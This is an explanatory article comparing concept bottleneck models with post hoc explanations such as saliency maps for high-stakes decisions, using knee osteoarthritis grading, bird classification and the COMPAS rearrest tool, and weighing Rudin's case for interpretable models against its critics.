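# Interpretable by construction or explained afterward: concept bottleneck models in high-stakes decisions

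## Concept bottleneck models, and the two ways to make a model understandable

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts that people have names for, such as a bone spur in an x-ray, and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Researchers propose such models for medicine and other fields where a wrong prediction can seriously harm someone and users need to know what the predictions are based on. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave its standard example, in which a radiologist uses a model to help grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis and asks why it reported a severe case.

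Radiologists grade knees on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no arthritis) to 4 (end-stage) and is based on three signs: a narrowed space between the bones, bone spurs, and sclerosis, a hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage. According to *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026), a difference of one grade can move a patient from conservative treatment to injections into the joint, and surgical pathways typically require at least grade 3 for a knee replacement. Human readers are not very consistent in their grading. *Automatic Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis from Plain Radiographs* (Tiulpin, Thevenot and colleagues, 2017) cites studies that put agreement between readers at a quadratic kappa of 0.56 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

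A *high-stakes decision* is one that can seriously harm a person if it is wrong, such as a decision about diagnosis, bail or credit. Plenty of machine learning falls outside this class. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) think an interpretable model is probably unnecessary for advertising, or for a task whose result a person can check afterward, such as outlining the chambers of the heart.

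### A heat map or a list of concepts

The radiologist could get two different answers. One is a saliency map, a heat map that a separate procedure lays over the x-ray to mark the regions that mattered for the grade. The other is a list of the concepts from which the model had to compute the grade.

Grad-CAM, a common way to draw saliency maps, uses an internal layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse grids. Each grid responds to some visual pattern wherever it occurs. For each value in a grid, Grad-CAM computes how much the score for the chosen grade would rise if that value rose. It averages these results over the grid and uses the average as the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the result over the image.

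Tiulpin and colleagues applied the method to two networks that grade knees. They built one to receive only the two sides of the joint and adapted the other from a standard network trained on everyday photographs. On 5,960 test knees, the two performed about equally well, each with a kappa of 0.83. Yet for a grade 2 knee that both graded correctly, the purpose-built network's map highlighted the bone spurs, while the standard network's map highlighted the center of the joint. Saliency maps are therefore useful for revealing a difference that accuracy figures would have missed.

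Saliency maps still leave part of the radiologist's question unanswered. She cannot tell from a bright patch at the edge of a bone whether the network detected a spur there or only a texture that tends to accompany arthritis. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that a saliency map shows which part of the image is relevant but not what the network does with it. Her example is a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

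The maps also miss the finding fairly often. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) compared maps with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings on chest x-rays. With the better of their two networks, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single point. They also tested whether the maps could help flag wrong predictions, by combining the model's own confidence with a measure of how tightly the map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure never raised the area under the ROC curve for error detection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by more than 0.011.

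A concept bottleneck model would give the radiologist a list of scores, such as grade 2 for joint space narrowing on the inner side, grade 1 for a bone spur on the inner side of the shinbone, and zero for sclerosis. The model computes the severity grade from these scores alone. If she believes the bone spur is an artifact of the image, she can set its value to zero and see whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.

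### Black boxes, explanations and interpretable models

A *black box* is a model whose computation people cannot follow. Rudin writes that the model may be too complicated, as deep neural networks tend to be, or its owner may keep it secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a finished model produced by a separate procedure. Examples include saliency maps and simpler models that imitate a black box's outputs. A model is *interpretable by construction* if its designers constrain its form in advance so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations, because an interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

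An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model computes, which requires more than matching the model's outputs. For example, a simple formula might use patients' ages to reproduce most of the grades that a network gives to knee x-rays. The formula would still be an unfaithful explanation, because the network receives only the x-ray and not the patient's age.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) call a saliency map faithful if it marks all the regions that substantially influence the model's output and no others. A common test removes the marked regions from the image, most important first, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. A map can cover a lesion convincingly and still fail this test. However, the results also depend on how the regions are removed. When Poolpol and colleagues blacked out regions of breast MRI scans,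 the map methods did hardly better than a random ranking of regions. When they instead cut the same regions out of the network's internal computation, every method clearly beat random. A hospital that wanted to check whether its heat maps were faithful would therefore first have to decide how to measure faithfulness.

Interpretability comes in degrees. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models where people understand how all the variables act together to models with one light constraint, such as requiring that the prediction never fall when a certain variable rises. Rudin and colleagues similarly separate fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and often prefer the former.

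What counts as interpretable also depends on the domain. Rudin and colleagues describe building an interpretable model as an optimization problem in which the designer minimizes the model's average error plus *C* times a penalty for being hard to understand, subject to constraints on the model's form. The constant *C* sets how much the penalty counts relative to error, and the designer has to choose penalties and constraints that suit the data. Limiting a model to a few variables makes it easier to follow when the data is a table of patient records, but limiting it to a few pixels doesn't help when the data is a photograph. For images, one possible constraint is a concept bottleneck, which requires a layer of the network to match concepts that people have labeled.

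### The two stages

In symbols, the model computes

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The *concept predictor* g, usually a deep network, turns an input x, such as an x-ray, into the predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), which are k numbers, one for each concept. The *label predictor* f turns ĉ into the predicted outcome ŷ. *Concept accuracy* is how well ĉ matches the concept labels, and *task accuracy* is how well ŷ matches the true outcome.

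Koh and colleagues proposed a simple way to turn an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model. The designer resizes one of its layers to k units and adds a term to the training loss that teaches each unit to predict its own concept. Training therefore requires images with concept labels, which are expensive, but the trained model needs only the image.

The label predictor is often linear, and *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) makes linearity part of the definition. A linear f gives each concept a weight that a user can read. Koh and colleagues used a linear predictor in their bird classifier, but their knee model had a small network with two layers of 50 units between the ten concepts and the grade. To learn how that model uses a bone spur, a radiologist would have to change the bone spur value and see how the grade responds.

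Many models use concepts without a bottleneck. Some predict the concepts and the outcome side by side, so correcting a concept does not change the outcome. Others feed the last stage both the concepts and other information from the image. Knee-xRAI, a recent example, measures joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis and summarizes them in 50 numbers. The version that Irfan and colleagues deploy combines these numbers with 768 image features that a separate network extracts from the x-ray. A user who corrects a measurement in such a system cannot isolate its effect, because the image features may still reflect the old value.

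### Where the idea came from

The two-stage design predates its name by more than a decade. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used it to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as age, hair color and eyeglasses, ran them on both faces, and had a final classifier compare only the two lists of scores. They recognized that many cues to a person's identity are hard to put into words, so they built a second set of classifiers that scored how closely a nose or mouth resembled that of a reference person.

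In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling's *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (2009) used a layer of 85 attributes to recognize kinds of animals for which the system had no training images, only a description in terms of those attributes.

End-to-end neural networks, which predict the outcome directly from pixels, soon overtook these systems in accuracy. Concept layers were then used mostly when there were few training examples, until deep networks with concept bottlenecks began to reappear for particular tasks, including the diagnosis of retinal disease in 2018. Koh and colleagues turned the idea into a general method, reported that it could compete with end-to-end networks, and studied what happens when a user corrects the concepts. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, including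 two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

### Training the two stages

Each training example consists of an input x, its concept labels c and its true outcome y. The loss T measures the error in the predicted outcome, and the loss D measures the error in the predicted concepts, summed over all k of them. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, which minimize the following quantities over the whole training set.

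| Scheme | Loss for the concept predictor g | Loss for the label predictor f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | D(g(x), c) | T(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | D(g(x), c) | T(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | T(f(g(x)), y) + λ·D(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time as g |

Under independent training, f is trained on the true concept labels. In use, it receives g's predictions, which contain errors, so its inputs differ from its training data. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training f on the output of the finished g, so f can adjust to g's errors. Joint training updates g and f together, so error in the predicted outcome also changes g.

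The weight λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to an outcome error. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network whose middle layer need not match the concepts. As λ grows very large, the joint model approaches the sequential one. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds. They also trained a knee model with λ = 0.01 to test the effect of a low weight. Its concept scores matched the real concepts less closely, and replacing them with the correct values made its grade predictions slightly less accurate.

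According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), joint training often gives the best task accuracy but allows the concepts to drift from their intended meanings. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to those meanings but tends to perform worse, and sequential training is a compromise between the two.

### Soft concepts, hard concepts and intervention

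For a yes-or-no concept, g produces a probability, say 0.7 for a bone spur. A model with *soft* concepts passes on the 0.7 or the raw score behind it (the logit). A model with *hard* concepts passes on only 1 or 0. It can round the probability or, as *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, draw the value at random, with a 0.7 chance of a 1. Soft concepts preserve the uncertainty of g, but they also leave room for leakage, where the scores carry information beyond the named concepts. Hard concepts leave less room for leakage but, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes, often lower task accuracy because they discard information in the probabilities. Most of the models in the survey by Knab and colleagues use continuous scores.

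An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept value by hand and lets f recompute the outcome. In the knee model, the user simply overwrites the predicted grade of the bone spur with the correct one. The sequential and joint bird models pass logits to f, and nobody can say what the correct logit for a red wing is. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. They also replaced related concepts together, so one answer about wing color set the values for every wing color. These experiments used the dataset's labels in place of answers from a radiologist or birdwatcher.

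An intervention changes only the input to f, not anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score could then make the predicted grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis. In the standard design, an intervention also leaves the other concepts unchanged, so correcting the score for one bone spur does not update the estimate for another.

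### Knees and birds

Two datasets recur in research on these models. One is a set of knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows people who have knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where a data point is one knee at one visit. The outcome is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, with the lowest two grades merged so it runs from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are graded scores for joint space narrowing (two locations), bone spurs (four) and sclerosis (four). The researchers dropped eight other concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays.

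The OAI labels belong to individual images, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels. However, two readers assessed joint space narrowing, while only one assessed spurs and sclerosis. If a participant never reached grade 2 in either knee, nobody scored spurs or sclerosis, so the dataset's users filled in zeros. For those people, eight of the ten concept labels come from the grade, not from a reading of the x-ray.

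The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts marked 312 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, with one worker per label. The labels were noisy, partly because some workers saw a red belly where others saw a reddish-brown one. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave all its birds the same labels. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, for example, every crow was given that label. They kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

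Because of this cleaning, a bird gets the label for its species' belly color even if a branch hides the belly, and a female gets the plumage labels most common for her species even if the sexes differ. Since the species determines all 112 labels, a network that recognized the species and looked up its attributes would achieve perfect concept accuracy without detecting each attribute in the image.

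In both applications, people can inspect the concepts and how the model uses them to make a prediction, but they cannot follow the deep network that turns pixels into concepts. This leaves open whether the bottleneck makes the whole model interpretable or only its last step.

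## The argument for building high-stakes models interpretable

Whether a bottleneck is enough depends on why people should be able to follow a high-stakes model at all. The most prominent answer is Rudin's. Her argument has four premises:

1. A post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box. If it were, it would equal the black box, and people could use the explanation on its own.
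2. People cannot trust an explanation that is wrong in a tenth of cases, so they cannot trust the black box it explains either.
3. An interpretable model need not be less accurate than a black box.
4. People who make high-stakes decisions have to find a model's mistakes and combine its output with facts it lacks. A black box makes both harder.

Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Rudin and colleagues add the qualifier "if possible". Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but she had not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk. The third premise is false for any such task, and the other premises then only describe drawbacks to weigh against the black box's better predictions.

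### COMPAS and the model that imitated it

Rudin's main example of an unfaithful explanation concerns COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting rearrest. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model that approximated COMPAS's scores. The linear model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this does not follow. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and it may not depend on race except through age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the outputs of a model that doesn't.

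Rudin would call ProPublica's model a summary of predictions, or a trend, rather than an explanation. She does not claim that COMPAS is fair, and she and her colleagues write that its dependence on race is still unclear.

According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it, and the owner could settle the question about race by looking at the formula. Publishing a neural network that grades x-rays would not make it readable in the same way.

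The first premise is more convincing for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, such as ProPublica's imitation model, than for partial descriptions. The statement "This model has no input for race," for example, could be completely true without being a copy of the model. Rudin's separate objection to partial descriptions, such as saliency maps, is that they often leave out too much to be useful.

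The second premise also needs some interpretation, because doctors rely on many tests that are wrong more than a tenth of the time, and can do so sensibly if they know the error rate. Rudin's worry is that a user who sees an explanation for one patient cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. If the explanation looks odd, the user also can't tell whether the fault lies in the explanation or in the black box, and has to troubleshoot both. Explanations can also be wrong more than a tenth of the time. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method for ranking input features only approached 85% agreement with the black box.

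### Defenses of simplified explanations

Several philosophers accept that post hoc explanations are partly false but argue that they can still be useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes a dilemma in which a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, while a simplified one must be partly false. It responds that science is full of useful simplifications, and that people can learn from them as long as they remain aware of where these are inaccurate.

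Sullivan's example of a useful falsehood is the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Her contrasting example is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. This assumption made the model overstate farms' share of the pollution, and it was later dropped. On one influential view of simplification in science, the gas law succeeds, unlike the nitrogen model, because it distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

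This shows a gap in Rudin's argument, since an explanation can be unfaithful in ways that don't matter to its user. But it doesn't justify the methods people actually use. Sullivan applied the same standard to the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods and found that they often fail it. If Rudin is right about COMPAS, ProPublica's linear model fails it too, because it was wrong about what its readers wanted to know. Knowing where an explanation differs from the model would help, but a radiologist looking at a heat map usually can't find out.

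Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend these explanations on the basis of their practical benefits. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists working with AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency masks than with the black box alone. Experts given explanations were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021), in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. They call this ability functional understanding, an idea that draws on Páez's view, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that explanations are meant to make a model understandable to the people it concerns.

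Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on such benefits is mixed. They cite studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine, and one in which people with explanations performed worse than people without them. They propose remedies, such as making doctors record their own judgment before they see the model's. More importantly, the lung study compares a black box with explanations to a black box without them, so it has no bearing on Rudin's claim that an interpretable model would be better than either.

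Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgments, and that we rely on these experts anyway. They see no reason to hold machines to a higher standard. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an unfaithful explanation is worthless. It is a weaker reply to Rudin, because a hospital cannot hire a doctor whose reasoning it can read step by step, but it may be able to use a model whose reasoning it can read that way.

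Mathematical work also gives the faithfulness premise some support. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied how much a person learns from an explanation of a single prediction, such as a refused loan. Before receiving the explanation, the applicant knows only that the bank's model is one of the many functions that would refuse this application. The explanation rules out some of these functions. Günther and colleagues call it informative if it also narrows down what the model might predict for other people. More precisely, for a random sample of cases, there must be a positive chance that the remaining functions allow fewer combinations of predictions than before.

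They proved, for tabular data, that common explanations fail this test when the model can be arbitrarily complicated. One is the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a tiny change in each input. It can be exactly right for the applicant's own income and debts, but the function may bend sharply just beyond them, so the applicant learns nothing about anyone else. Counterfactual explanations, such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified", are also uninformative for this class of models. Explanations become informative if the applicant also knows that the model is simple in some way, for example that its output and slope both change slowly.

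This is a better reason for constraining models than Rudin's first premise, because it applies even to explanations that contain nothing false. But it still allows a middle position between constraining a model and relying on explanations alone. Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with facts about the model, such as how stable its predictions are, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards that would provide such facts. A model's predictions can be stable enough for its explanations to be informative even if the model is far too complicated for anyone to read.

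### Accuracy, mistakes and missing facts

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, diagnoses and prior arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretability led to larger gains because it let researchers interpret the results, notice errors in the data and process the data again.

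Her comparison for COMPAS is a list of three rules, which predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of the following is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The person has more than three prior offenses.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The CORELS algorithm found the rules by minimizing the share of people the list misclassified plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

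Rudin also has a hypothesis about why simple models do so well. Finite data often permit many models with nearly the best possible accuracy, and researchers call this group of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that people can follow. Finding them may be difficult, and Rudin admits that interpretable models often take more computation and expertise to build.

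More recent work treats the premise as a default that still needs testing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reads Rudin as placing the burden of proof on whoever claims that interpretability reduces accuracy, but adds that the accuracy claim "must be tested, not assumed". *Epistemic Compression* (2026) restates her conclusion for settings where conditions change after training, and reports that simple models won 80% of the comparisons it collected there. Images are a harder case because neural networks have a clear advantage, so Rudin's claim depends on building interpretable networks that match the accuracy of opaque ones.

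The fourth premise is about using a model once it exists. If people mistype 1% of the entries in COMPAS surveys, about 73% of surveys will contain at least one error, assuming 130 entries per survey and independent errors. A defendant has little chance of discovering that a typing error raised his score. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know COMPAS leaves it out. If they used the three rules instead, they would see immediately that the seriousness of the crime was not included.

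Rudin's medical example is a network studied by Zech and colleagues that learned to use "portable" on x-rays, a word that described the x-ray machine rather than the patient. She writes that either an interpretable model or a black box with an explanation would have exposed the problem. Post hoc explanations can therefore help find mistakes even if they are too unreliable to justify a decision to a patient.

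### Policy proposals and existing law

Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger one would forbid organizations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. Selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. The weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This would force organizations to try building an interpretable model, and would let others judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability.

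Both proposals address a conflict of interest. A company can charge for each prediction of a secret model, but few would pay for three rules that fit on an index card. The company also doesn't suffer the consequences when a wrong score leads to a longer prison sentence. Rudin suggests paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. She also warns that the stronger rule could discourage companies from working on useful applications if regulators applied it too broadly.

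Existing law mostly requires explanations, not interpretable models. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rudin reads the regulation as requiring only an explanation, and finds it unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, likewise thinks that data protection laws offer weak guarantees because they don't require explanations to be faithful. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. Leonelli thinks this implicitly requires that people be able to contest the reasoning behind a decision. According to Günther and colleagues, what the two laws require, separately and together, was still under debate in late November 2026.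 Some rules require even less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that India's central bank requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing. *Epistemic Compression* predicts that medical regulators will move toward favoring interpretable models by 2031, at least for systems that make high-stakes decisions autonomously.

### What the argument means for concept bottlenecks

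A concept bottleneck model does well on the first premise, but only for the step from concepts to outcome. With a linear label predictor, the concept scores and their weights are the actual calculation, not an approximation of it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes a concept score. A bottleneck that adds up the contributions of its concepts meets this condition exactly. An explanation is semantically faithful if the concept's name also describes what the score encodes. In the paper's example, a score labeled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so the label is incomplete even though changing the score has exactly the predicted effect.

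The same could happen with a knee if a score labeled "bone spur" responds to a texture that tends to accompany bone spurs. A radiologist who sets the score to zero will see the grade fall by exactly the amount the weight implies and draw the wrong conclusion about why the model predicted severe arthritis. This resembles the error Rudin attributes to ProPublica, whose model used race where COMPAS may have used age and criminal history. A bottleneck rules out this kind of error in the second stage, but a concept's name can still misdescribe what its score measures.

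The second premise means something different for a bottleneck model. If the concept predictor is wrong about bone spurs in a tenth of knees, its mistakes are about the knees, and a radiologist can often detect them by looking at the x-rays. She cannot use the x-rays to check whether a saliency map describes the network correctly. However, high concept accuracy does not prove that a score measures the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues caution that a model may rely on misleading correlations and still get high concept accuracy if the validation data contain the same correlations.

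The move from tables to images matters most for the accuracy premise. A court clerk can look up the age and prior offenses used in the three-rule list, and everyone agrees on what they mean. An x-ray comes with no such features, so a bottleneck is trained to predict them from pixels for a simple model to use. Rudin's argument carries over only if these predicted features represent the concepts they are named after. Otherwise, a reader can follow the label predictor's formula but can't tell what its inputs mean.

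Concept bottlenecks are most promising where experts already define the outcome by a standard set of concepts, as radiologists do for arthritis. This is partly why Koh and colleagues expected them to suit medicine. Elsewhere, someone first has to choose the concepts. Rudin and colleagues mention a skin-lesion dataset whose labeled attributes might lack the key concept that a network used to recognize malignancy.

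On the fourth premise, the bottleneck gives users a place to enter what they know. A radiologist can overwrite a wrong bone spur score and see what the model leaves out. The knee model has no concept for cysts, for example, so if she finds one, she knows to account for it herself. She is better off than a judge who does not know that COMPAS ignores the current crime. But the concept scores would not necessarily have revealed a model's reliance on the word "portable". If the word had raised the scores for several signs of disease, the radiologist would have seen only that the scores were high.

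Rudin and colleagues cite Koh and colleagues' work on concept bottleneck models as evidence that networks can become more interpretable without losing accuracy. However, they also want all of a network's information about a concept to pass through that concept's unit, and they point out that accurate concept predictions do not guarantee this. They add that the step from concepts to outcome often remains a black box, which is a reason to prefer a linear label predictor.

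### Concepts found after training

Developers can get a list of concepts more easily by training an ordinary network and looking for the concepts afterward, instead of building a bottleneck. A common tool for this is a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict a concept from a weighted sum of the values inside the finished network. Koh and colleagues trained probes on their standard networks and compared the probes with bottleneck models.

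| Measure | Probe on a standard network | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Knees: root mean square error | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Knees: correlation with the labels | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Birds: share of concepts wrong | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| Birds: F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The bottleneck was clearly better on both datasets. The bird error is for independent and sequential training; joint training reduced it to 3.1%. Koh and colleagues also tried probes on a network designed to learn its own interpretable features without concept labels. Its error on knees was 0.68, no better than the standard network's. If developers know in advance which concepts matter to radiologists, it helps to train the network on those concepts.

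The result is not very surprising, because training a bottleneck model can adjust the whole network to predict the concepts, while a probe can only reweight features the network has already learned. It also doesn't show that the standard network ignored bone spurs, since the network might have encoded them in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Madsen and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate probe could rely on information that the network never uses.

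Another disadvantage of a probe, even an accurate one, is that it doesn't let the radiologist test whether a narrow joint space affected the grade. Koh and colleagues explain that when a probe detects the narrowing, nobody knows how to change the network's internal values to alter that concept alone. In a bottleneck model, the radiologist can change the score for narrowing and see whether the grade changes.

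Neither approach would show her how arthritis works. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that accurate predictions show that a model matches outcomes, and a faithful explanation shows how the model computes its predictions, but neither shows that the disease works the way the model does. Their argument concerns opaque models, but it applies equally to the weights in a concept bottleneck model.

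### Tasks that seem to need a black box

Leonelli agrees with Rudin about post hoc explanations but argues that her solution, choosing an interpretable model over a black box, is no longer possible in many domains. Public agencies, hospitals and courts are adopting large language models, which a decision tree cannot replace.

The proposed alternative uses a language model only to read the documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of named variables connected by explicit probabilities, for the reasoning. When someone applies for benefits, the language model would extract values for variables such as employment status, income and residency. The Bayesian network, which experts have specified in advance, would then compute the conclusion. An applicant could challenge a particular variable or connection.

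Madsen and colleagues are more optimistic about the language model itself. They trained one with 8 billion parameters and put a concept bottleneck just before its output, using a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Each output score is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that no concept accounts for. The remainder makes this design looser than the knee model's, but it is at least visible. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

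Leonelli's design has the same two stages as a concept bottleneck model, and the same difficulty. The Bayesian network can be entirely open to inspection, but its conclusions depend on whether the language model has assigned the right values to the network's variables. Leonelli calls this step the most technically uncertain part of the design.

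## The objection that the concept predictor is still a black box

Concept bottleneck models have the same weakness as Leonelli's design, because the label predictor, f, works only with values that a deep network, g, supplies. Critics argue that people should be able to follow a high-stakes model from input to output. A bottleneck model's output is f(g(x)), and they argue that nobody can follow g. If they are right, the model is not interpretable, however simple f is. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, accept that the step from concepts to outcome is transparent but object that the step from input to concepts "remains a black box".

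Supporters of concept bottleneck models mostly accept that the concept predictor is still a black box. Knab and colleagues write that a bottleneck provides "selective interpretability", meaning people can follow the model's reasoning about concepts even if the underlying processing stays complex. Supporters and critics disagree about how much that is worth.

### Three claims within the objection

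The objection contains three claims that need different answers:

1. *Relocation*: the concept predictor is as opaque as the network it replaced, so the bottleneck has only moved the black box.
2. *Meaning*: a score labeled "bone spur" need not track bone spurs.
3. *Regress*: to explain g, people have to use saliency maps or other post hoc tools, which Rudin's argument rejected.

A concept predictor's accuracy is separate from how easy it is to understand. A network that nobody can follow might detect bone spurs perfectly, while the rule "report a spur if the corner of the image is white" is easy to follow but does not detect spurs.

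Critics often shift, without saying so, from the claim that a bottleneck only relocates the black box to a claim about what its concepts mean. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, call standard concept prediction a black box and infer that people cannot check what the concepts mean. They think a standard bottleneck is interpretable only if concepts mean what their names suggest, an assumption they consider often unjustified. They are right that a user can't learn a concept's meaning by inspecting an opaque network, but she may still be able to test it in some other way.

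*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) makes the claim about meaning. It applies post hoc explanations to a bottleneck model and reports that the concepts do not seem to correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Durán and Jongsma (2021) make the regress claim in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, but they direct it against all attempts to make medical AI transparent and do not discuss bottlenecks.

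### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts the risk of severe arthritis from two concept scores between 0 and 1. Its label predictor first computes

score = −3 + 2 × narrowing + 3 × spur

and then turns the score into a risk with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). For one knee, g reports 0.2 for narrowing and 0.9 for a bone spur. The score is −3 + 0.4 + 2.7 = 0.1, and the risk is about 52%. If the radiologist sets the spur to 0, the score falls to −2.6 and the risk to about 7%. The explanation "the spur raised the risk" is true of f, and anyone can confirm it with a calculator.

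Now suppose g never learned to detect spurs. One hospital in the training data treats many severe cases and puts a marker in the corner of its x-rays. Most knees with the marker had spurs, so g learned to output 0.9 when it detects the marker and 0.1 when it doesn't. Real networks have learned similar shortcuts. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a study by DeGrave and colleagues that examined networks trained to diagnose Covid-19 from chest x-rays. Many were highly accurate but relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

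With the narrowing score fixed at 0.2, the model would behave as follows:

| X-ray | Spur score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, no spur | 0.9 | 52% |
| Marker, no spur, score set to 0 by hand | 0 | 7% |
| Marker covered, no spur | 0.1 | 9% |
| Spur, no marker | 0.1 | 9% |

The explanation of the 52% is still right that the second score contributed 2.7 points and narrowing only 0.4, and that setting the second score to 0 lowers the risk to 7%. But it is wrong about the knee, which has no spur, and about what in the x-ray led to the prediction. A radiologist might wrongly conclude that the model would have predicted a low risk for a knee without a spur, when this knee has none and the model predicted 52%. The error in the last row is more dangerous, because the model misses a real spur and its explanation gives the absence of a spur as a reason for the low risk.

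If the radiologist examines the x-ray in the first row, she will notice that there is no spur and correct the score. But if the knee has both a spur and the marker, the score of 0.9 agrees with what she sees, so nothing alerts her to the problem.

Even her correction may not do what she intends. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a bird model whose "curved beak" score responds to cues from the whole species. The label predictor learns to use the score as evidence about the species. When a person examines the beak and corrects the score, the new value means something different from the values the label predictor learned from. The paper does not measure how much this harms corrections.

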